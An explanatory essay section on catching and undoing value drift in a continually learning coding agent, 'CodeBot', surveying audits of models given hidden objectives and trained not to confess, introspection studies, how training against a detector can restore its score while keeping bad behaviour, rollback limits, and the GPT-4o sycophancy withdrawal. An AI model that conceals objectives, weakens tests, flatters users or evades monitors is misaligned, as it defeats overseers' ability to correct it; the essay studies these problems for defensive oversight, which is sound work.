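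All 33 models had something to find, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would invent a sinister purpose for a harmless update. The method also depends on narrow training. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary web text as special training data, no investigator did well. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. A week of CodeBot's feedback would cover many users and projects, so training on it would probably be closer to the broad case.

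### Looking for a hidden objective

Developers may also suspect that an update has given an agent an aim it conceals. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit its reward, and three teams found the hidden objective. Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of people. They gave each of 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The models learned these behaviours either from example conversations or from documents describing them, and were then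 trained in one of two ways not to confess.

The investigator made ten guesses in each attempt and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by talking to the models in the ordinary way, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual conversation format, and didn't look inside the target.

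Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

Internal evidence helped in some cases. One model opposed AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this through conversation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a dictionary of the model's internal features, the investigator succeeded in 8, because it could base its questions on features about regulation and criticism of government. Two of the tools that did not use the model's internals succeeded in 15.

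The model that faked its solutions is closest to a drifted CodeBot. Its dictionary showed features related to programming contests and their test formats. This was a good clue, but the investigator, Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not guess correctly. A more capable investigator might have done better, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025.

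Internal tools can also create false leads. When the investigator steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The benchmark doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because every model had a hidden fault and the investigator could make ten guesses about it. Each test also gave the investigator only one model to examine, while CodeBot's developers would have an earlier checkpoint for comparison, which should make their job easier.

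### Refusing what nobody can interpret

Turner's procedure includes a rule that the agent shouldn't adopt an update that causes "some crazy uninterpretable diff". The rule is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the update, but the numbers in a weight change are just as hard to read as the weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that such changes "are not generally interpretable".

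Minder and colleagues' Gemma experiment gives a rough idea of how much current methods can explain. They ran the old model as far as its middle layer, passed its activations to the remaining layers of the new model, and measured how much the resulting predictions differed from the new model's own. Adding what the crosscoder had learned about the new model closed 78% of this gap for the first few words of an answer, but only 59% over the whole answer.

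Another test added only what the crosscoder had failed to capture. Over the whole answer, this closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoder's features did, so the part of the change that nobody could interpret mattered at least as much as the rest. These results come from one layer of a small model after a large change, so a daily update to CodeBot might be easier or harder to explain.

The more explanation the rule requires, the more ordinary updates it would block. If it required a complete explanation, it would probably block almost all of them. A 90% threshold would still have blocked Gemma's training as an assistant, which is a fairly ordinary update. A 50% threshold would have allowed that training, but with about two-fifths of the difference unexplained. The rule would be strictest with broad, mixed updates, the kind CodeBot gets from its users.

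A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean the update is safe either. Suppose an update makes CodeBot write tidier code in every conversation and weaken tests in 1% of them. A method could explain 95% of the difference between the two versions without explaining the change in how CodeBot handles tests.

Interpreting features also takes some judgement. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers ranked features by how much training had changed them and kept the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each subject area. They then picked features by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned topics such as deception, toxic content or refusal. This is a sensible way to find suspected faults, but it could miss a change that nobody has a word for. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used a language model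 to sort the disrupted features into categories based on short descriptions, so a poorly described feature could easily end up in the wrong category.

Turner's wording suggests a milder rule, since not every change that is hard to interpret is a "crazy" one. Developers could record how much of each past update they managed to explain, and hold back any update that was far harder to explain than usual. If they can normally explain 60% of an update but only 20% of a new one, something odd has probably happened. This rule would let the agent keep learning, but it would miss any value drift that looked like an ordinary update.

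### Whether the old measure still fits

A check built on the old network can help only if it measures the same thing in the new one. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions from early in pretraining could still steer a model after it had finished training as an assistant. But *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that the directions of features kept shifting even after the features had taken on a clear meaning, and settled only late in training. Perhaps a direction can shift a fair amount and still be close enough for steering, but not accurate enough for measurement.

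*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how far training had moved a model away from its usual character as an assistant. The shift was about 0.06 standard deviations when measured with a direction built on the original network, but about 0.63 with the same kind of direction rebuilt on the trained network. A developer using only the old direction would have concluded that training had barely affected the model's character.

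If an update changes what CodeBot classifies as honest, a direction rebuilt from the new standard will measure that standard, and the score could look fine despite the change. Developers would do better to use both the old and rebuilt directions and investigate any large disagreement.

A direction may also fit some situations better than others within a single network. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared persona vectors built in different languages, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The English vector had a similarity of 0.918 with the vectors for languages with plenty of training text, and 0.713 with those for languages with little. If a model moved along the persona direction of a language with little training text, the English vector would capture only about 71% of the shift. A check built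 in English could therefore underestimate CodeBot's drift when people use it in those languages.

Tracking features through learning, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes, has the same difficulty. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed dictionary to every checkpoint and defines the drift of a feature *f* as

Δ*f* = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation at the first.

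Suppose CodeBot has a feature for admitting failure, and the feature's average activation falls from 0.30 to 0.12 over six months. This drift of −0.18 gives the developers a reason to look at how CodeBot reports its mistakes. The method also identifies features whose activation rises or falls with the reward, which could help the developers find the cause. Some of these features may concern only the layout of an answer, such as line breaks.

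This comes close to what the Initiative asked for, and it works on models that learn from reward. But a fixed dictionary has no entry for a concept the agent acquires later. If developers rebuild the dictionary each time, they must match the new features to the old ones. The 50 features that once made CodeBot refuse might all remain while a new feature overrides them.

### Asking the model

Turner expected his agent to need less of this machinery, because it could partly see for itself how it makes decisions. Researchers have begun testing whether language models have any such ability.

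In the usual experiment on model introspection, researchers secretly add the direction for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed and correctly named the concept, for example "all caps". The paper warns that the other details the model reported about the experience may have been made up.

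Detection rates depend heavily on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts. The model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. An agent with a similar ability could detect some changes in itself well and almost always miss others.

A model's reports about its internal states also depend on how researchers prompt it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) put concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Normally the model denied that anything had happened. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts had been added, raising the information in its answers from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. A perfect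 score with nine equally likely concepts would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs in the model's middle layers that it had detected the concept, even while it denied this. The signs weakened in the last few layers. The researchers therefore learned more by reading the network than by asking it. This supports Turner's belief that a model has information about its own state, but it also suggests that we shouldn't rely on what the model reports.

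These experiments test whether a model detects a brief disturbance. Value drift is different because learning changes the network that has to detect it. An agent might accurately report its current values without detecting that they have changed.

Models can sometimes describe what training has done to them. Many of Sheshadri and colleagues' models readily disclosed their hidden behaviours when asked. The models therefore seem to have had some information about what they had learned, which is probably the best support here for Turner's view. But when the researchers trained the models not to disclose these behaviours, disclosure became much rarer while the behaviours remained.

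Developers can also train a model to report on itself. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers planted a different known behaviour in each of many copies of a model and trained a single add-on to make each copy describe its own. They then tested the add-on with copies that weren't used in its training. Goel and colleagues trained a similar add-on to make a model describe how its weights had changed, and report accurate descriptions in two early tests, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned facts. CodeBot's developers could attach such an add-on to each new version and ask what the week's feedback had taught it. They would still need to test how well it describes unplanned changes, since it learns from behaviours that researchers planted.

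Turner made the stronger claim that an agent would understand itself better than outsiders can. To test this, researchers could give the old CodeBot and an equally capable but unrelated model the same access to the changed CodeBot's activations, and count how many planted changes each identified. If the old CodeBot did much better, its similarity to the new version would be an advantage. Results so far show that models have some knowledge of themselves, but not that they have an advantage over an outsider with good tools.

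### Training against the detector

Including even a good detector's score in CodeBot's reward would make the detector less informative. CodeBot would learn to avoid whatever sets the detector off, but training can improve the score without fixing the problem the detector is meant to find.

In the earlier example, an update moved the activations from (3, 4) to (2, 3), and the harmlessness score fell from 5.0 to 3.6. If the developers reward a score of 5.0, training could move the activations back to (3, 4) and undo the harm. But it could also move them to (7, 1), which also scores 5.0. Both changes earn the same reward, so training won't favor the real repair unless it is easier to reach. A real layer has thousands of activations, so there are far more ways to restore the score while keeping the bad behavior. If that behavior earns reward in other ways, as CodeBot's weakening of tests does,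 training will tend to keep it.

Once CodeBot has been trained to produce a normal score, that score may show only that the training worked, and may no longer be evidence that CodeBot is harmless.

Sheshadri and colleagues provide only indirect evidence, because they trained their models not to confess in words but didn't train them against any internal detector. Tools that read activations helped the investigator with some of the models that were trained less strongly, but made the results worse for those trained more strongly. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Those groups also differed in how they had learned their behaviours, so training against confession explains only part of the gap. Training directly against a detector could well damage it more.

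Developers can avoid some of this by using an alarm only to decide what to investigate. If CodeBot's honesty score falls, they can find the feedback that caused the drop, remove those examples and retrain from the earlier checkpoint, without rewarding the score. They can also keep one detector out of training and use it only for the final decision.

Even if the detector's score never enters the reward, selection can favour updates that the detector misses, just as it can favour updates that fool an overseer. After thousands of updates, any drift left in Turner's agent would be the kind its inspection couldn't detect.

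## Rollback: what a backup restores and what it leaves

If neither the trial nor the inspection catches the drift, Turner's procedure relies on backups. Rollback means restoring an earlier checkpoint and discarding every later update. It doesn't require understanding what went wrong inside the network, only a checkpoint saved beforehand. But a learning agent also changes things other than its weights, and some of those things aren't in any backup.

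### What a full restoration covers

Suppose CodeBot's developers discover in June that it has been weakening tests since March, and they want to restore the version from February. They have at least seven things to deal with.

| What may have changed | If the developers leave it alone | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | CodeBot keeps the habit | February's checkpoint |
| Optimiser state | The next updates keep pushing the weights the same way | A copy saved with the checkpoint |
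| Memory | Notes about skipping checks bring the habit back | February's notes, at the cost of useful ones written since |
| Tools | A script that CodeBot wrote goes on disabling tests | An earlier version of each tool |
| Instructions | CodeBot still reads a rule it wrote for itself in April | An earlier version of the file |
| Other copies | They keep the habit and may pass it on | The same restoration for every copy |
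| Effects in the world | Customers still run the broken software | New work, such as repairing it |

The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Many optimisers carry over part of each step into the next, so that one odd batch of data doesn't throw training off course. Say CodeBot's optimiser carries over 90%. If the developers restore February's weights but keep June's optimiser state, then even perfectly neutral feedback will be followed by further movement in June's direction, adding up to

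0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

times the length of the last step before the rollback. Saving the optimiser state with each checkpoint avoids this.

Memory is harder to roll back because agents copy and condense it. A summary can preserve a fact after someone deletes the original note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that rollback should also cover summaries, small add-ons to the weights, checkpoints made by merging others, and cached results. It also recommends that developers test the agent again after restoring it. The survey notes that existing studies of poisoned memory suggest these requirements but don't prove them.

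When several teams share an agent's procedures, a faulty one can spread well beyond the team that first used it. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that a company would have to identify everyone using the faulty version, withdraw it, restore the work that depended on it, and investigate any unauthorised actions. They also point out that restoring software can't heal an injury caused by a robot or give a patient another chance at treatment they missed.

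Restoring the agent without restoring the world can cause new mistakes. If CodeBot paid a supplier in May and the developers restore its memory from February, that memory will have no record of the payment, and CodeBot might pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that classified 435 works, suggests linking every action to the records that justified it, so that people who find a bad record can work out which decisions to repair. The survey found that researchers covered rollback less often than any other stage of an agent's memory.

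### Old instructions with new memories

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested the effect of restoring an agent's instructions while leaving its memory alone. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and had a written description of itself, which originally asked for careful reasoning that acknowledged uncertainty. An edited version asked for short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was in force, the agent repeatedly met users who preferred speed and confidence, and it decided which of these interactions to save. Tallam then restored the original description.

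The test had five tasks with no clear right answer, such as deciding how to handle a suspicious payment. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Empty | 2.0 |
| Edited | Empty | 7.0 |
| Edited | Saved interactions | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Saved interactions | 5.4 |

Tallam's "hysteresis ratio" is the share of the change that remains after the restoration:

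(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

A ratio of 0 would mean that the agent had fully returned to its original behaviour, and 1 would mean that restoring the description had no effect. About two-thirds of the change remained. The agent also matched its own description less well than before, scoring 3.6 compared with 7.0 in every other condition.

Tallam calls this a narrow proof of concept, with one family of models, a handful of tasks written for the purpose, and no changes to the weights. The experiment also had no control agent with the same memories and a description that had never been edited. The users had asked for quick, confident answers, which might have made any agent more decisive, so the experiment can't show that the edit itself had a lasting effect. The lesson for planning a rollback is much the same either way, because restoring the old instructions didn't bring back the old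 behaviour while the new memories remained.

A follow-up pilot collected 240 answers from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured how far the answers' meaning had shifted, without using a model as judge. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. The pilot is weaker evidence than the original experiment, though its ratios look like a replication. The agents' memories were a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, and Tallam warns that any change to a prompt might shift the answers this much. No condition both restored the description and cleared the memory, so the pilot can't separate the two explanations.

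Tallam also argues that delay makes a partial rollback less effective. An edited description affects what the agent saves, and the saved material may later become training data. Developers should therefore review an agent as often as its deepest changeable part changes. If CodeBot's weights change every day, reading its instruction file once a month won't be enough.

### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

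Developers might prefer to undo only the change that caused the trouble. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent's edits to its own software can be reversed this way. They gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, 600 tasks that each required a lasting change to a simulated agent, for example to its settings, tools or files. The model had to write the change, specify what to record before making it, and write a program to undo it.

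Even a simple edit needs a record. If the agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the edit overwrites the 30, and the undo program can't restore it unless something saved it. The right way to undo an edit can also depend on the agent's earlier state. For example, if the setting didn't exist before the edit, the program should delete it.

Sah and colleagues therefore ran each edit and its undo program from many different starting states and checked whether the agent returned to where it began. To pass, the undo program had to succeed in all 10 practice states and in at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden sets. Of the 600 edits, 478 did their job. Of those, 281 passed the test and 197 (41%) failed it, so they weren't reliably reversible. An agent that kept every edit that improved its performance would have kept those 197 as well.

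The model's undo programs worked for all 96 useful edits to settings but for only 1 of the 76 useful edits to middleware, a chain of small programs that process requests in order. Undoing a middleware change means restoring that order as well. The undo programs failed mainly because the model had to write them in a limited language that had no commands for some of these repairs. An automatic procedure could find a working undo program for only 48 of the 197 failures in that language, but for 191 once the researchers added more commands. With the larger language and up to four attempts, the model itself repaired 180. The 41% therefore largely reflects the tools the model had, and isn't an estimate of the share of self-edits that are irreversible in general.

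Ordinary backups did even better. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues allowed a second, legitimate change after the first, then tried to undo the first without losing the second.

| Method | Successes when the second change was elsewhere | Successes when it was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything from a backup | 0 | 0 |
| Restore only what the first change affected | 300 | 159 |
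| Run the model's undo program | 243 | 131 |

Restoring the full backup always failed because it erased the second change. Restoring only the affected values worked whenever the changes were in different parts. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that the model's undo programs never succeeded where this simpler method failed. They hope their method will help where no direct backup is possible, but they haven't shown that it does. Their simulation also left out outside services and anything irreversible.

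These results suggest that undoing a single weight update would be difficult. CodeBot's updates all alter the same weights, so there is no separate part to restore. Subtracting the March update from June's weights wouldn't produce the CodeBot that would have existed without that update, because training calculated every later update from weights the March update had already changed.

Notes are easier to separate, but one note can lead to others. Deleting CodeBot's note that a user hates delays would leave its later note that skipping a check had delighted that user. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that traces what the agent derived from a faulty memory, keeps anything with independent support, and redoes the work that affects the final answer. In 150 constructed cases, it produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time and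 kept all the sound memories. The best alternative, which let a language model judge what to repair, was correct 77.3% of the time. But when the agents reused their repaired memories, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time with the tracing method and 12.1% with the alternative, which redid more of the work.

The method also needs a detailed log of what the agent read before each step, and someone has to identify the faulty memory from which to start tracing. That may be impossible when drift comes from an accumulation of harmless notes, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' household agents, because no single note is to blame.

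### Finding the last sound checkpoint

Developers who restore a whole checkpoint have to decide how far back to go. Suppose CodeBot was sound at release, its developers have saved 1,024 checkpoints since then, and the latest one weakens tests. They could start by checking number 512. If it's sound, the drift began later, and if it weakens tests, the drift began there or earlier. They then check the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Each check halves the number of possible starting points, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so ten checks find the first bad checkpoint. The developers restore the one before it.

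Programmers call this bisection and use it to find the change that introduced a bug. At Cursor's pace, 1,024 checkpoints would be about seven months of releases. The search is also easier than noticing the drift, because the developers now know which habit to test for. If they know when a faulty reward was in use, they can start there.

Bisection reliably finds where drift began only if the drift persists once it appears. Suppose CodeBot weakened tests between checkpoints 300 and 500, stopped, and began again at 900. Checkpoint 512 would pass, so the developers would search only the later half and restore checkpoint 899. That version behaves well, but it descends from versions that weakened tests and might take up the habit more easily than checkpoint 299 would.

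Each test also has to be reliable, since one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If a test is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Running each test five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 99%, but takes 50 runs in all. Repetition doesn't help if the test makes the same mistake each time.

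Gradual drift may not have a first bad checkpoint. If CodeBot's score falls by half a point with each update, as in the earlier example, bisection with a 3-point threshold would correctly identify update 7 as the first to exceed the threshold and restore update 6, which has already lost 3 points. Developers who want the original values back would have to restore an earlier checkpoint.

The developers also need to have kept the checkpoints. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,024 copies would fill about 55 terabytes, not counting the optimiser state. If they kept only every sixteenth checkpoint, they'd need 64 copies and six tests, but might have to discard up to 15 sound updates to return to a saved checkpoint.

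### How OpenAI withdrew an update

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can give agreeable answers higher ratings, much as CodeBot's users favour a clean test result.

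Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

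The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

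Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". It's reasonable to call this value drift relative to what the developers intended, since the model favoured pleasing people across many kinds of conversation. It wasn't self-modification, because OpenAI's staff chose the reward and ran the training.

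The rollback was about as easy as a rollback can be. OpenAI controlled the servers, still had a version it was happy with, and the fault showed up within days. A subtler fault might have lasted until several later updates had built on it. But restoring the old model couldn't take back the advice people had already received. OpenAI had also seen cases where a user's saved memories made sycophancy worse, so memories saved during those few days might have kept some of the effect going. The rollback alone didn't fix the cause, and OpenAI said it would also refine its training techniques and add sycophancy tests to its release process.

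### Going back to try again

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes making a return to an earlier stage a routine part of training. The plan is meant for early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts, on the assumption that nobody will soon understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time.

Developers would start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it to be a helpful and honest assistant. At several points they would audit it with many methods at once, including behavioural tests and inspections of its internals. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, for instance by reading training logs or testing earlier checkpoints. They would then rewind the assistant training as far as necessary, change whatever seemed responsible, and train again. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped, or change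 their plans if the attempts kept failing in the same way. If they found more warning signs after release, they would look for the cause again.

Finding the cause matters because retraining in the same way would probably produce the same fault. Anthropic reports, for example, that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 exploited their rewards on coding tasks, and that adjusting the training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

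The plan depends on two guesses: that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model without them will then very likely be aligned. Anthropic says it isn't certain of either. It warns that repeated attempts could select for a model that the audits miss. It thinks developers with many different, excellent audits could perhaps repeat the process thousands of times without much damage, but with only two or three audits and bad luck, a handful of attempts could let a dangerous model through. Anthropic recommends that researchers build deliberately misaligned models to see if any can get past all the audits.

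This plan is harder to carry out for an agent that never stops learning than for a model that developers train once. CodeBot's developers would have to audit every update for as long as CodeBot is in use, so even with a low failure rate they would repeat the loop many times. Wei and colleagues add that a set of test tasks stops giving independent evidence once its results have influenced the next version. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't solve this, because the developers' choices still depend on the scores. Long-running agents would need a steady supply of new tests.

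### The drift that gets past the checks

Simple arithmetic shows how much drift could remain if developers revert every bad update they detect. Suppose 10% of candidate updates are drifted, and the checks catch 90% of those and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 candidates, 900 are sound and all of them pass. Another 100 are drifted, and 10 of those pass too. The share of accepted updates that are drifted is

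10 / (900 + 10) ≈ 1.1%.

That sounds small, but the chance of at least one drifted update among 100 accepted ones is

1 − (900/910)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

CodeBot would reach that point in about three weeks at Cursor's pace. A second check of the same quality could help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it misses the same cases as the first.

| Checks | Drifted updates that pass, out of 100 | Chance of at least one in 100 accepted updates |
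|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 66.9% |
| A second check that misses the same cases | 10 | 66.9% |
| A second check that catches half of what the first misses | 5 | 42.5% |
| A second, independent check | 1 | 10.5% |

This is why Anthropic asks for largely independent audits. But even two independent checks only postpone the problem, because the chance of having accepted a drifted update climbs back to 67% after 1,000 accepted updates, or about seven months at the same pace.

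The result also depends on how often training produces drift. If 90% of candidates had drifted, a single check of the same quality would pass 100 sound updates and 90 drifted ones, so nearly half of the accepted updates would be bad. Developers can't observe this rate directly, but they can count rejections. The check would reject 9% of candidates in the original example and 81% in this one. When a check rejects most candidates, developers should be suspicious of those that pass, and they'd do better to fix the training than to keep drawing new candidates from it.

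These figures measure the chance of missing a drifted update, not the harm it would do. One such update might do very little harm, and later monitoring might catch it. But the calculation treats updates as independent. A CodeBot that has started to care too much about clean results may produce experience that pushes it further in that direction, and one missed update would then make another more likely.

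### The cost in lost learning

Rollback discards good learning along with bad. OpenAI withdrew the whole GPT-4o update, including its fresher data, to get rid of the sycophancy. An old version may also have faults that later updates had fixed. If CodeBot learned in April to recognise a new kind of malicious software, the version restored from February will not recognise it.

The loss depends heavily on how soon developers notice the drift. With one check, the first drifted update is, on average, the 91st accepted. If the developers notice immediately, they lose only that update. If they notice 30 updates later, they have to discard 31 of 121 accepted updates, about a quarter of what CodeBot learned. With two independent checks, the first drifted update is, on average, the 901st, and after the same delay they have to discard 31 of 931, or about 3%.

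A stricter check can therefore preserve more learning overall, even if it rejects some sound updates. If the second check wrongly rejected 5% of sound updates, the developers would still keep about 92% of them, compared with 74% if they relied on one check and took 30 updates to notice each failure. One check could preserve more learning if the second raised many more false alarms, or if drift usually became obvious within a few updates.

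Developers can also recover some of the loss by training the restored version on the experience it missed, leaving out whatever they think caused the drift. For CodeBot, that might mean removing every accepted edit that touched a test file. If they guess the cause wrong, they will teach the old version the same habit again, and if they remove too much, they will lose the lessons they were trying to save. The retrained CodeBot is also a new, untested version, so it has to go through the trial and the inspection like any other update.

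All of these losses grow while developers wait. Going back after a week of drift loses a week of learning, but going back after six months loses a much better product that customers depend on. That gives developers a strong reason to look for some other explanation for the alarm.

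## Precommitment: binding the agent before its values change

Developers who dread losing six months of work might talk themselves out of a rollback, but unlike a drifted agent, they still have the values that made them set up the alarm. In Turner's story only the agent can restore the backup, so the changed version has to decide. The old version would choose to revert, but the reasoning that once led the agent to protect its love of diamonds now leads it to protect its liking for machines. Precommitment is meant to solve this by fixing the later choice while the agent still has its old values.

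### Ulysses and the young Russian

The usual example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay with them. He would most like to hear the song as a free man and then sail home, and he would least like to stay on the island for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes three ways of planning in such a case:

- A naive chooser picks the best route and assumes that he will follow it. He sails unrestrained, hears the song and never gets home.
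- A sophisticated chooser first predicts what he will want when he hears the song. He orders the crew to tie him to the mast, and gets home slightly humiliated.
- A resolute chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. This differs from sophisticated choice only under certain conditions, which Ulysses doesn't meet because the song changes what he wants, so here too he would choose the ropes.

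According to the Encyclopedia, it's doubtful that choosing against your own preferences to carry out an earlier plan makes sense. If Ulysses were free and preferred the island, all things considered, it's hard to see what would make him sail on. He might care about keeping to his plans, but that would be one of his preferences, and a stronger one could outweigh it.

Ulysses only has to get through a short spell of madness, and afterwards he will be glad of the ropes. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a longer-lasting change. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. If he loses his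 ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes. The friend can ignore your later pleas because addiction clouds your judgement, as the song clouded Ulysses's. But the middle-aged Russian may be thinking clearly, and we usually believe that someone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. Parfit suggests that the wife may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her husband can't release her on the young man's behalf.

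Value drift is more like the Russian's change than Ulysses's. It lasts, it needn't make the agent any worse at reasoning, and the drifted agent won't be grateful that it was bound. CodeBot might argue, calmly and quite well, that its developers should forget about the release-day version.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) raises two difficulties. If the older man is a different self, then the young man gave away somebody else's land. The wife has also changed over the roughly twenty years, and may no longer be bound by what her younger self promised. The second difficulty is a practical one for AI, because an overseer that keeps learning alongside the agent could lose the values it was supposed to enforce. A frozen checkpoint would keep those values, but would gradually become less able to interpret what the agent was doing.

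### Resolutions and constraints

A constraint limits what the later self can do, whereas a resolution is only a decision, which the later self can drop. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, illustrates the difference with a Ulysses who works in an office and walks home past a bar called the Sirens. He wants to have dinner with Penelope, but he knows he will prefer a few beers when his friends call out to him. The social theorist Jon Elster would advise him to take another road. Elster defines committing yourself as doing something now that leaves you with fewer options later.

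The philosopher Scott Shapiro thought that a genuine decision could bind an agent by itself, because once Ulysses has decided to go home, the bar is no longer an option. Verbeek objects that someone can truly decide to go home and still end up in the bar through weakness of will. On Verbeek's view, a plan gives Ulysses a reason not to reopen the question unless he learns something new. He can still break the plan, but doing so would be irrational.

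That may be enough for an office worker, but a learning agent will have learned a great deal between making its plan and the alarm sounding, and it can always claim that some of this is a reason to reconsider the plan.

Resolutions are also weak against slow change. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi thinks he would still be a reliable pacifist at 95% of his original reluctance, so he decides to take five pills and stop. But after five pills he cares a little less and is comfortable with losing another 5%. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* applies the story to an AI that edits itself. The first version allows a fall to 95%, the next to 95% of that, or 90.25%, and so on. After ten rounds about 60% is left, though no version went beyond its own limit.

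If Gandhi swore an oath to stop at five pills, that would be a resolution. Alexander also suggests that he give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Gandhi could still take the sixth pill, and the threat would deter him only if he still cared about his possessions by then. An agent that had drifted from valuing diamonds to valuing machines might not mind losing diamonds, so its earlier version would have to put machines at stake.

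Elster points out in *Ulysses Revisited* that people normally have no reason to discard options, delay rewards or impose burdens on themselves. For precommitment to be worthwhile, an agent needs a fairly definite fear about its later self. It also needs constraints that it can't remove. Turner's agent can read and rewrite its own weights, which helps it to study itself but also lets it undo the constraints it sets. To bind itself properly, it would have to give up some of that access.

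### The last chance to revert

Turner's agent may realise that an earlier update has changed its values and undo that update, if doing so is "still motivationally possible". Turner calls this a "saving throw", a term from role-playing games for a last dice roll to escape disaster.

How much of the old value has to be left? Suppose that reverting is worth 10 points by the old value and costs 6 by the new one. If the agent gives the old value a share *w* of the total weight, and the new value the rest, it reverts when

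10*w* > 6(1 − *w*), which means when *w* > 6/16 = 37.5%.

At 40%, reverting scores 4 points and staying scores 3.6, so the agent reverts even though the new value is already stronger. At 30%, reverting scores 3 and staying scores 4.2, so the agent stays as it is.

Sudden drift can remove this last chance. If one update cuts the old value's weight from 100% to 20%, the agent scores reverting at 2 points and keeping the change at 4.8, so it keeps the change even if it understands exactly what happened. To prevent this, it would have had to catch the update before it took effect.

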